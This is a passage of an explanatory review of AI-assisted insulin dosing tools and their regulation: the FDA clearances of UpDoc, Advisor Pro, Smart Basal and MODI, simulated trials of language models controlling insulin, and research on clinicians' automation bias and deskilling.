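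The d-Nav group had the same seven contacts, three in person and four by phone. Two Cambridge researchers, Mark Evans and Rajna Golubic, warned in a commentary that if the system needed this much contact to succeed, many services could not provide it. In another d-Nav study, *Impact of a Novel Insulin Management Service on Non-insulin Pharmaceutical Expenses*, staff phoned patients after two days, two weeks and four weeks to check that they were using the device correctly and following its doses. A clinic that buys the software but doesn't make the phone calls may not get the same results.

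Results from routine use are encouraging but harder to interpret. *Insulin therapy for type 2 diabetes*, a review of the d-Nav service, reports 2.2 severe lows per 100 patient-years, compared with an expected four or five. The service had no comparison group, and about 20% of patients left in the first year, possibly including some who had trouble with lows. In the trial, three of the 93 d-Nav users had a severe low within six months, a rate of more than six per 100 patient-years. The true rate could easily be much lower, since this estimate is based on only three cases, but the trial does not support the claim that d-Nav halves severe lows.

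### What the FDA reviewed

UpDoc went through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA therefore did not ask whether UpDoc improves glucose control. The 510(k) summary lists both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable".

UpDoc did submit usability studies, in which patients with varying experience of technology and clinicians who manage diabetes carried out the critical tasks. The FDA concluded that they could do so safely. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or the number of mistakes they made. UpDoc also submitted software tests, a hazard analysis and a description of its cybersecurity. The FDA reviewed the software at a major level of concern because a wrong dose can hurt someone.

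Equivalence to d-Nav is a reasonable argument for the dosing, because both products calculate insulin doses for the same kind of patient within a clinician's plan. It is a weaker argument for the conversation, because the device that measured glucose in the d-Nav trial also calculated the dose, so nobody had to read out a number and no software had to understand it. The FDA's summary does not contain the term "language model".

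The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes that UpDoc can make later without a new application. The summary announces six categories of change but lists only five. Some are minor, such as new colours or a better layout for the portal. Others could affect treatment:

- UpDoc may change the default fasting glucose range, the number of readings in the average and the highest dose that a clinician can set.
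- It may redefine the symptoms that the software recognises, including those of low glucose.
- It may add new insulin products and update their dose ranges.
- It may add doses for meals, based on the carbohydrates the patient reports, and sliding scales, which set a dose according to the current glucose reading.
- It may add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, and new ways to enter data, including voice commands.

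Adding meal doses would be the biggest step. Patients would have to report food several times a day, and mealtime insulin acts within minutes to hours, so a clinic would have little time to notice a mistake. Adding a language also matters more for UpDoc than for most apps, because UpDoc bases the dose on numbers the patient tells it.

Before the company releases any of these changes, UpDoc must pass all its automated tests and experts must review the new version. The dosing must stay deterministic. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly, and the software must convert every unit correctly. None of these strict software requirements obliges the company to show that patients do as well after the change as before it.

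UpDoc could not use this plan to let the language model choose doses. Steptoe expects later companies to push for that, giving the model a little more of the decision with each new product.

### Language models that choose the dose

There is a reasonable case for letting language models try to adjust insulin doses, because they can use information that the designers of a fixed rule didn't plan for, such as a remark about a skipped lunch or a pump that seems to be leaking. Researchers have begun to test this on simulated patients.

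In *DiabAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models control of a simulated insulin pump in 212 three-day tasks. The simulated patients had type 1 diabetes, and the tasks included exercise, illness, faulty sensors and leaks. Every hour, the model could give insulin or carbohydrate, request a finger-prick test or wait. A score out of 100 combined time in a narrow glucose range, time with low glucose and how much glucose varied. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 73.5. OpenAPS, an open-source program that adjusts insulin by fixed rules, scored 71.2, higher than the other four language models.

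Two of Li and colleagues' cases show how uneven the best model was. In one, a girl's sensor read too high and hid her low glucose. The model requested a finger-prick test, which showed a glucose of 50 mg/dL when the sensor had shown about 94. It then gave her carbohydrate, and it remembered the fault the next day. Her glucose was below 70 mg/dL 3.5% of the time, compared with 11% under OpenAPS.

In the other case, insulin was leaking at the point where the pump's tube entered a teenager's skin. The model replaced the tubing set after about 13 hours, and her insulin delivery recovered. The leak came back twice, but the model attributed its effects to unreported food or changing insulin needs and kept adding insulin. It requested 60 extra doses over three days and never replaced the set again. Her glucose was in the target range only 11% of the time, compared with 45% under OpenAPS. A real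 patient with type 1 diabetes could develop ketoacidosis in that time.

Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, keeps the language model but puts fixed limits on its doses. Sarkar first trained a controller by trial and error on simulated patients, then trained two small language models to imitate it and explain each dose in plain words. A deterministic safety layer checks every dose before the pump delivers it. It caps the amount of active insulin and blocks extra doses when glucose is already near 100 and falling fast.

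In simulated adults, the better of Sarkar's models kept glucose in range for 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for conventional dosing. The model also had a harder task, because nobody told it about meals. But glucose fell below 40 or rose above 600 in 1.6% of cases with the model and in 0.35% with conventional dosing. If those percentages refer to simulated days, a patient using the model would have a life-threatening reading about every two months. In simulated adolescents, conventional dosing was better on both measures. Sarkar correctly emphasises that the language models had fewer such failures than the controller they imitated, but the comparison that matters to a patient is with conventional dosing. A safety layer of this kind can block an overdose but can't detect when the model has proposed too little insulin.

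*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients* reports a randomised trial in 149 adults with type 2 diabetes. When an AI-based decision support system advised doctors on insulin doses, patients' glucose control was no worse than under senior endocrinologists.

Language models are already good at explaining glucose data, which is closer to the work UpDoc gives them. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.1 with a panel of six British diabetes clinicians. Both answered 144 patient questions about 12 cases written from real CGM traces, and the same clinicians then rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The model's answers averaged 4.4 out of 5 and the clinicians' 3.6, with the largest gap in empathy. Raters had major safety concerns in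 three ratings of the model's answers and three of the clinicians', or 0.7% of each.

This is a good result for explanation, but it doesn't show that the model could choose doses. Guo and colleagues designed the system to avoid advice on starting or changing medication, and ordinary code calculated the glucose statistics given to the model. The patients were also invented, so nobody could be harmed by following the advice.

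### Errors that a fixed dosing rule cannot catch

Separating the conversation from the dosing prevents a language model from inventing a dose or getting the arithmetic wrong, but the model can still pass the wrong information to the dosing rule. Cui, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *If Only My CGM Could Speak*, measured errors of this kind in a system that answers patients' questions about their glucose, where a language model chooses a calculation and separate code runs it. The best models gave the right value for 94% of standard questions but only 88% of questions based on what real CGM users had asked. Most errors came from misunderstanding what the person wanted or which dates they meant. UpDoc's conversations should be easier to interpret because the software asks for specific facts, but it will still make some errors.

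Suppose that on day 10 of the titration example the patient says "sixty-six" and the software records 166. The three-day average becomes 165, so the rule raises her dose from 14 units to 16 when it should have cut it to 12. She also gets no advice about treating her low blood sugar. Every calculation is correct, and the maximum dose limit does not prevent the increase because 16 units is far below it.

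The simplest protection is to repeat the number and ask the patient to confirm it. She may well notice a wrong number, especially if she feels shaky, but someone who answers the same questions every morning can easily say yes without listening. A Bluetooth meter is safer because it sends the reading directly. But it can't report whether she took last night's insulin. A patient who forgot three injections could get a higher dose when she needed only a reminder.

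The Stanford trial is the best test so far of spoken readings, but it was too small to reliably find rare mistakes. Its 16 speaker users together logged about 800 days of data. If the speaker had dangerously misheard one report in 1,000, the trial would have had about a 45% chance of including no such errors. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 patients checking in every day would have an average of one such error a day.

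Some of the patient's answers also need interpretation. Under the American Diabetes Association's rule, the dose goes down after a low if there is no clear cause. If the patient says she "didn't eat much" the night before, someone has to decide whether that counts as a clear cause. If the language model decides, it influences the dose, even though a fixed rule calculates it. A stricter plan would reduce the dose after every low, whatever the patient says, and let a clinician reverse the change. That would slow some titrations but keep the language model out of the decision.

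Errors can also occur when the system replies to the patient. A language model could state the wrong number of units, which the company can prevent by inserting the dose directly from the rule's output. Follow-up questions are harder to control. A patient might ask whether she can take a few extra units after a birthday dinner, and a friendly, plausible reply could amount to a dose change that no clinician approved. The FDA's summary describes no specific safeguard against this and gives no error rate for the conversation. A reviewer can check the dose by rerunning the rule on the logged numbers, but would need to compare the log with a recording of the patient to find a misheard reading.

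## Glucose-sensor apps that recommend insulin doses

UpDoc changes insulin doses only within a plan that a clinician has written. In 2018 the FDA let the Israeli software company DreaMed Diabetes sell Advisor Pro, which is stricter because a clinician must approve its proposals before they reach a patient. DreaMed's app MODI, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, is looser and sends dose changes straight to patients. Smart Basal, an app from the sensor maker Dexcom that the FDA cleared in November 2025, falls between DreaMed's two products. A clinician sets the starting dose and limits, and the app then recommends a dose every day.

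The table draws on the FDA's decisions on Advisor Pro (reproduced by Innolitics) and Smart Basal (reproduced in Innolitics' *Dexcom Smart Basal*), and on the announcement of MODI by DreaMed Diabetes (2026).

| | Advisor Pro | Smart Basal | MODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | CGM readings, pump records, meals, and finger-prick results if available | CGM readings, doses the patient logs, the clinician's settings | CGM readings and insulin data |
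| Outputs | New pump settings and advice on habits | A daily dose of long-acting insulin | Changes to injected insulin doses |
| Permitted patients | People with type 1 diabetes on a pump, aged over 6 and under 65 | Adults with type 2 diabetes on glargine U-100, a long-acting insulin | Adults with type 2 diabetes who inject long-acting insulin, with or without rapid-acting insulin |
| Exclusions | Pregnancy, injected insulin, other glucose-lowering drugs, automated insulin delivery | Rapid-acting insulin, automated insulin delivery; not recommended in pregnancy | Not in the announcement |
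| Limits | Bounds on how far settings can change | The clinician's maximum dose, a cap in the algorithm, 90 days per course | Not in the announcement |
| Clinician's part | Sees every proposal and approves, edits or rejects it | Enters the settings, can see each day's dose and stop the course | No set-up and no approval of individual doses |

### Advisor Pro and the clinician's approval

Advisor Pro proposes changes to three pump settings rather than choosing single doses: the background flow of insulin, the grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers, and the expected fall in glucose from one unit. If a teenager's glucose is too high after most lunches, the software might propose one unit for every 9 grams of carbohydrate instead of every 10, so a 60-gram lunch would get 6.7 units instead of 6. A wrong setting is worse than a single wrong dose because the pump will apply it at every meal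 until someone corrects it.

The FDA had little clinical evidence. In one study, nine specialists and the software each reviewed data from the same 15 young patients. Their proposals were broadly similar for two of the three settings but differed on the third, the correction factor. In the other study, six patients followed the software's advice and seven followed a physician's. Time in range rose and low readings fell in the software group, but the agency concluded that the studies were too small and short to establish a benefit. It thought the likely benefits were convenience and more frequent adjustments.

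The case for safety depended heavily on the clinician. A sensor can be wrong, and the first protection the FDA listed against bad data was the clinician's ability to reject an unsafe recommendation. The agency also noted that clinicians might rely on the software too much (a form of automation bias), which would weaken this protection.

Some of the exclusions in 2018 arose because the software tracked only one glucose-lowering drug, insulin from the pump. The FDA warned that if another drug was also lowering glucose, the software could reach a false conclusion and harm the patient.

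DreaMed expanded the range of patients who could use its product long before it removed the clinician approval step. In 2021 the FDA cleared a version for people who inject insulin. The 2023 version, called endo.digital, added people over 10 with type 2 diabetes, according to the clearance documents that Innolitics reproduces. A clinician still had to approve, change or reject each recommendation, and the patient saw only the approved plan in an app. AccessGUDID's *Diary Mobile App*, which describes that app, says the algorithm "may have" assisted the clinician.

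### The trial against physicians

The main evidence for Advisor Pro comes from Nimri, Battelino and colleagues (2020), in *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system*. They randomly assigned 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes to insulin adjustments guided by the software or by physicians. All used insulin pumps and attended one of seven specialist centres in the United States, Germany, Slovenia and Israel. Both groups received adjustments every three weeks for six months.

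The aim was to show that the software was non-inferior, meaning that its results were no worse than the physicians' by more than a preset margin. Nimri and colleagues found that patients spent 50.2% of the time with their glucose in range with the software and 51.6% with physicians, a difference of about 20 minutes a day. The software was also non-inferior on time below 54 mg/dL, according to a release from the research group, the NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020). No one in the software group had a severe adverse event.

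According to the same release, HbA1c fell by 0.32 percentage points with the software and by 0.19 points with physicians, but only the fall with the software was significant. That difference in significance overstates the software's advantage, because the groups differ by only 0.13 points and the two confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

The trial is good evidence that the software can propose settings for patients like these about as well as diabetes specialists do. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen without the specialists. According to the release, physicians in the software group were highly satisfied with the software and 85% wanted to keep using it, so the trial compared physicians who had the software with physicians who didn't. Physicians were also involved in the hospital trial of 149 adults, where they reviewed the AI's doses every day, according to Consultant360.

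The benchmark was also modest, since patients in both groups were out of range about half the time, even with adjustments every three weeks, which few clinics could offer. In *Adjustment of insulin pump settings in Type 1 diabetes management* (2020), Nimri, Oron and colleagues compared the software with 17 physicians from 11 countries. The physicians differed considerably from each other, so software can fall well within the range of their recommendations and still be wrong about a particular patient.

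The trial was also too small to rule out rare harm. The 54 people in the software group had no severe events over a total of about 27 patient-years, but the true rate could still be as high as about 11 per 100 patient-years. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, a 2025 systematic review, reports that DreaMed had not fully disclosed how the algorithm works, so outsiders can't easily work out where it would fail.

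A family doctor who uses Advisor Pro might well get proposals as good as a specialist's, but the trial did not test whether the doctor would spot a bad one.

### Smart Basal and a plan with an end date

Smart Basal has a narrower task than Advisor Pro because it handles only one kind of insulin, taken once a day. The clinician enters a starting dose, a maximum dose and how much to reduce the dose after an episode of low glucose. The patient wears a Dexcom sensor and logs each injection, and a server calculates the next dose. Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears First CGM-Integrated Basal Insulin Dosing Optimizer for Adults* explains that the software uses all of the sensor's readings instead of one fasting value, which should make it less sensitive to a single unusual morning reading.

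The course ends when glucose is consistently in the target range, when the patient or clinician stops it, or after 90 days. The time limit is a sensible safeguard because, as with a maximum dose, the patient goes back to a clinician if the software can't find the right dose.

Dexcom tested an early version in 14 adults at two American sites, with no comparison group. Time in the target glucose range rose from 30.8% to 51.5%, and patients spent almost no time with low glucose. Five of the 14 reached a final dose within the 35 days allowed, and two reached the maximum dose their clinician had set. Some improvement was to be expected, since patients were starting insulin or still looking for the right dose.

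Clinicians in the study reviewed each of the app's dose recommendations before passing it on to the patient, and they accepted 387 of 401 without a change. They changed 13 because an outage had cut the software off from data it needed, and one because a patient had logged the same injection twice, which led the software to recommend no insulin.

In over 400 reviews, clinicians changed the dose 14 times, always to correct a problem with the data and never because they disagreed with the algorithm's judgement. The lack of disagreement is a fair argument for dropping the review, but a patient at home may be less likely than clinic staff to notice that a dose of zero makes no sense.

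Dexcom changed the algorithm after the study, partly to cope with patients' mistakes. It checked the new version by running it on the study's data and in simulations, and the FDA accepted these checks. Patients using the product act on the app's recommended doses without a clinician reviewing them first, but the agency's summary describes no clinical study of this use.

Experience from ordinary use will take time to build up. Dexcom's *What is the Smart Basal feature in my app?* describes the feature as in limited release in 2026. The FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page for this class of dose calculator lists two recalls of Insulet products in 2025 and one adverse-event report, from 2022, that covers two episodes of low glucose. A list this short is reassuring only if many people use the products and report problems.

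### MODI and the missing evidence

MODI does not require a clinician to approve each dose or enter initial settings. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* describes it as a prescription app, so a clinician still decides whether to prescribe it. The app presumably starts from the doses a patient already takes, but DreaMed does not explain this in its announcement.

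DreaMed overstates MODI's novelty in calling it the first app to bring automated dosing to people with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. Healio's *Insulin dosing system associated with 1% HbA1c reduction in type 2 diabetes* (2019) reported that in February 2019 the FDA cleared a d-Nav app that delivered insulin recommendations directly to the patient. But d-Nav, like UpDoc, works within a physician's plan, as Innolitics' *d-Nav System* notes. MODI is new because it needs no such plan, even for patients who also inject rapid-acting insulin.

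A search soon after the clearance found no FDA summary for MODI, though one may still appear, and DreaMed's announcement cites no clinical study. For now, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the app can't look up its dose limits, exclusions or supporting data.

Three studies come close to filling the gap:

- Nimri, Weizman Demri and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Support Tool for Self-Management of Insulin Dosing in Type 1 Diabetes*, report on 16 young adults who received dose advice directly from a DreaMed-linked system every two weeks for 12 weeks. Time in range rose by 3.5 percentage points and nobody had a severe adverse event. There was no control group, and these patients had type 1 diabetes, for which MODI is not cleared.
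- DecenTrialz's *Prospective Evaluation of a Dose Guidance System for People With Diabetes* lists a randomised study of direct advice in up to 45 people in Israel and Slovenia, 30 of them with type 2 diabetes. Patients follow the advice for six weeks. The listing dates from May 2025 and gives no results.
- TrialX's *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes* describes a trial of MODI itself, without a control group. Each participant has two weeks of standard treatment and then 13 weeks with the app.

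Unless the listing for MODI's safety trial was out of date, the FDA cleared MODI before the trial was complete. The listing shows the trial as recruiting on 27 June 2026, and anyone who joined after that day could not have finished before 10 October. DreaMed announced the clearance on 28 September.

The trial also still relies heavily on clinicians to choose who takes part. An investigator must judge each person suitable for automatic insulin guidance and able to operate the devices. The trial excludes people who have recently had ketoacidosis, have had more than one episode of severe low blood sugar in six months or are taking steroid tablets. Participants' doses of other diabetes drugs must have been stable for four weeks. If DreaMed sells the app to a wider group, the trial will provide little evidence about the patients most likely to come to harm.

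Software that tracks only glucose and insulin can miss that a patient is taking steroids. Suppose a woman with type 2 diabetes takes prednisone for ten days after a COPD flare-up. Her glucose rises, and the software raises her insulin dose. When the course ends, her glucose falls within days, but she is still on the higher dose, and her blood sugar drops too low during the night. The software would then cut the dose, but a clinician who knew about the prednisone could have cut it earlier and prevented the low. MODI may well ask patients about steroids, but the announcement doesn't mention it.

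A 16-week randomised trial by another group gives better evidence that sensor-based advice can help people with type 2 diabetes. The University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) describes the trial, in which 30 people adjusted their insulin using either an algorithm's weekly recommendations or their own blood glucose checks. Time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm and from 50.2% to 55.3% without it, according to HospiMedica's *CGM-Based Algorithm Enhances Insulin Dose Adjustment in Type 2 Diabetes*. The effect was large, but the trial was small, and some of the improvement may have come from the sensor, because only the algorithm group could use CGM data to guide treatment.

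### Approving the tool instead of the dose

The FDA allowed this shift without a new regulation. It had created a category for software that recommends insulin changes when it approved Advisor Pro, and it later cleared Smart Basal in the same category. The category's rules require robust data on clinical validity and forbid use in automated insulin delivery. They do not require a clinician to approve each recommendation, although that condition applied to Advisor Pro itself.

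There are good reasons to drop the requirement that a clinician approve each new dose. If a clinic had 500 patients receiving a new dose every day, approving them at 30 seconds each would take more than four hours a day. A reviewer who almost never finds anything to change will probably stop looking closely. DreaMed's chief executive, Eran Atlas, is also right that the alternative is often no adjustment for months.

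But a single approval has to replace many small ones, so the doctor needs more information before giving it. A doctor who prescribes a drug can read the trials and the label, and knows which patients should not take it. The doctor should also be able to find out which other medicines an insulin app takes into account, what it does when the sensor stops or gives wrong readings, and when it refers the patient back. Dexcom has published much of this for Smart Basal. The information matters more for MODI, because no clinician sets a maximum dose for the individual patient, but less of it is public.

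Participants in the MODI trial wear FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors. Abbott found that some sensors in this product line read falsely low, which could lead a dosing app to recommend the wrong dose, just as it could lead a pump to deliver one.

When a clinician no longer reviews each dose, the patient decides whether to follow the app's recommendation. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial of a mealtime dose calculator that adapted to its user. People with type 1 diabetes accepted 78.7% of its recommendations, compared with 93.5% of those from an ordinary calculator, and more often took less insulin than advised. Their time in range was no better with the adaptive calculator. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether patients rejected bad advice or distrusted good advice.

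Approving the tool now looks reasonable for basal insulin in type 2 diabetes, provided a clinician sets a maximum dose and there is an end date. It would be better to wait for the MODI trial before approving it for mealtime insulin without those limits.

### Twin Health and treatment with fewer drugs

All these apps can change insulin doses, but none can show patients that a different diet might reduce the insulin they need. Twin Health, a California company, sells a system designed to do this. It combines a CGM, an activity tracker, a smart scale and a blood pressure meter with an app that predicts how each food will affect the wearer's glucose. The app marks foods green, orange or red, and suggests exercise targets.

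In *Type 2 Diabetes Pharmacotherapy De-Escalation Through AI-Enabled Lifestyle Modifications* (2025), Pantalone, Xiao and colleagues randomly assigned 150 adults with type 2 diabetes and a body mass index of at least 27 to the Twin system (100 people) or usual care (50 people). The primary endpoint was an HbA1c below 6.5% after a year while taking no glucose-lowering drug except metformin. In the Twin group, 71.0% reached it, compared with 2.4% in the usual-care group.

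The contrast is so large partly because a patient could fail the endpoint either by having high glucose or by still taking a drug. In the Twin group, clinicians supervised the withdrawal of drugs as glucose improved, while drug use in the usual-care group rose or barely changed. A usual-care patient with an HbA1c of 6.2% on a well-chosen drug would have counted as a failure, although most doctors would be pleased with that result.

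The definition doesn't account for all of Twin's advantage. HbA1c fell by 1.3 percentage points with Twin and by 0.3 points with usual care, and weight fell by 8.6% and 4.6%, respectively. The greater improvement in glucose is impressive because the Twin group was also giving up its drugs. These differences in HbA1c and weight are a better guide to the benefit than the comparison of 71% with 2.4%.

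The exception for metformin also matters, because Pantalone and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on secondary endpoints that required an HbA1c below 6.5% without any glucose-lowering drug. It is fair to describe the result as patients using fewer drugs, but not as patients using none.

It is unclear how much the software contributed. Cleveland Clinic's *Randomized Clinical Trial Demonstrates AI-Supported Coaching Program Improved Outcomes* describes human coaches who chatted with patients every day for the first ten days, then as needed, and held video calls at two weeks and at one, three, six, nine and twelve months. The usual-care group had none of this. The trial therefore tested a package of sensors, predictions, coaching and supervised drug withdrawal, and a good coach with an ordinary CGM might have achieved much of the same result. Twelve people left the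 Twin group early, compared with two in usual care. The trial also took place at a single centre, which its authors acknowledge may limit how widely the results apply (Patient Care Online, 2025).

In the Twin group, insulin use fell from 24% to 13% of patients, and sulfonylurea use fell from 31% to 17%. Both drugs can cause low blood glucose, so these reductions are clear gains in safety. Use of GLP-1 drugs fell much further, from 41% to 6%, and use of SGLT2 inhibitors fell from 27% to 1%. But some GLP-1 drugs also lower the risk of heart attack and stroke. SGLT2 inhibitors also treat heart failure and kidney disease, so a patient with heart failure who stops taking one because her glucose looks good loses a treatment for her heart.

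## What clinicians and patients may lose in skill and judgement

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on the sound judgement of a clinician or patient, which the software may weaken. For example, a clinician can reject a bad dose proposal, and a patient can do a finger-prick test when a sensor reading doesn't match how she feels.

An AI agent that recommends doses could cause harm through automation bias, when a clinician accepts a wrong dose that she could have corrected, or through deskilling, when she has lost the ability to correct it. A doctor who trains with the software may also never learn to work out a dose. An on-screen warning might prevent automation bias, but it would not help a doctor who never learned the skill.

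Automation bias also includes missing a problem because the software did not flag it, according to a summary of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For example, a nurse might not phone a breathless patient because the monitoring agent sent no alert. Most of the trials below test only whether people follow bad advice.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The trial enrolled 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

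Doctors who received the flawed set scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received only error-free advice scored 85%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The other three recommendations were the same for both groups, so if the doctors did equally well on those cases, the gap on the flawed ones was about 28 points. Part of that gap exists because the first group missed out on correct advice, so measuring the harm done by the errors would require a comparison group working without AI.

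*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a study of 259 clinicians. Those who saw inaccurate AI predictions chose the right treatment 50% of the time, compared with 62% when clinicians worked alone.

People also accept more bad advice when rejecting it takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. A clinic risks the same result if it lets doctors approve a dose with one click but makes them type a reason for refusing it.

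Experience seems to offer some protection against accepting wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with it more often. This matters for chronic disease because tools such as Advisor Pro would be most useful to non-specialist doctors.

### Wrong doses in intensive care

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how 38 intensive care doctors responded to AI dose recommendations in a mock ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and set hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI recommendation. The doctor could revise the doses,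 and had to say whether they would stop a machine from giving the AI's dose. The researchers had invented all six recommendations and made two of them unsafe.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe doses. The paper's abstract gives 92%, but that figure also counts doctors who asked for senior help, which they did for 40% of patients before seeing any recommendation. Even 83% is a good result, though doctors would probably stop a smaller share in ordinary practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, and the doctors were under no time pressure. They also knew that the system had not been tested in a prospective trial, and a third of its advice was bad, which would keep most people alert.

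The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe doses. At these rates, if 1,000 dose proposals included ten unsafe ones, doctors would stop about eight of those, along with 287 safe ones. Some refusals of safe doses might be reasonable, because the doctors' own first doses for the same patient varied widely. But a clinic could hardly work this way, and if it pressed its doctors to refuse fewer proposals, they might well let more unsafe ones through.

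### Doctors who could see the outcomes

A clinician who follows a patient for months gets feedback, which should expose a faulty agent. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether feedback has this effect. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease, one after another, and decided whether to give each a new drug. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to the drug and half "lowly sensitive", but the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, and the doctor saw each outcome immediately.

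The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50.

The false labels led to differences in treatment that made them look correct. At those treatment rates, a doctor would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover but only about 14 of the others, simply because more of the first group got the drug. An agent that wrongly labelled a heart failure patient as unlikely to respond to a higher diuretic dose could seem right for the same reason.

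In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47. The AI labels account for the gap of about 20 points, but not for all of the benefit doctors saw in the drug, because people often credit a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, and no group worked without labels. Vinas and colleagues concede that trusting the label may have been a sensible place to start with an unknown drug and no other information. But after 60 patients, the doctors had good reason to doubt it.

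### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, reviewed past records from four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. After that, the software was on or off depending on the date.

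Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience.

| | Before AI | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
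|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, and it occurred at all four centres. Only four doctors improved.

Other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas to find. Data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel would help to settle this, but the study did not record it. Zhou (2025) makes this objection in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American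 gastroenterologists. She adds that differences between the patients probably remain after adjustment, and that it is unclear from the paper whether patients were randomly assigned to be examined without AI. The detection rate was also low to begin with, compared with the 35% target for American doctors.

The results in the column with AI on are another reason for doubt. Such software usually raises detection, but the rate with AI was lower than the rate before the centres had it. Chance could explain that difference. Budzyń and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that deskilling has made AI look better in earlier trials by worsening the results of doctors working without it. A change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern.

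The fall was also larger among the five female doctors, at 15.1 points, than among the 14 male doctors, at 2.9 points, which chance could explain. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination did not change.

It is also not clear that the doctors lost a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that time alone did not cause the fall, because such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in a few months. That is persuasive, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that they lost skill in that time. A change in attention seems more plausible. The paper cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths, and doctors who have learned to wait for the marks may search less actively without them. That would still harm patients, but it might be quick to reverse.

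Three groups of doctors wrote to the journal about the study. In one of the letters, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", because doctors who leave one task to a reliable tool can focus on other tasks. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

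The study is only indirect evidence about medication. Doctors find adenomas by spotting them on live video, whereas they change a dose by gathering facts about the patient and reasoning from them, often without hurry. Doctors who use AI in colonoscopy also still do the whole examination, while an agent that titrates insulin takes over the task itself. Clinicians would therefore get much less practice than the Polish doctors did, and could lose more skill. The loss would also be harder to notice, because colonoscopy centres can count adenomas but few clinics measure how well their doctors adjust insulin without help.

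### A Norwegian trial and the problem of trainees

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a slightly different measure from the Polish one. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies.

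For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. This trial had no separate comparison group either, and it can't rule out a small loss. But the adjusted fall in the Polish study was larger than any fall within the Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors. The two results may not conflict, because the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians stopped using it and had months to readjust.

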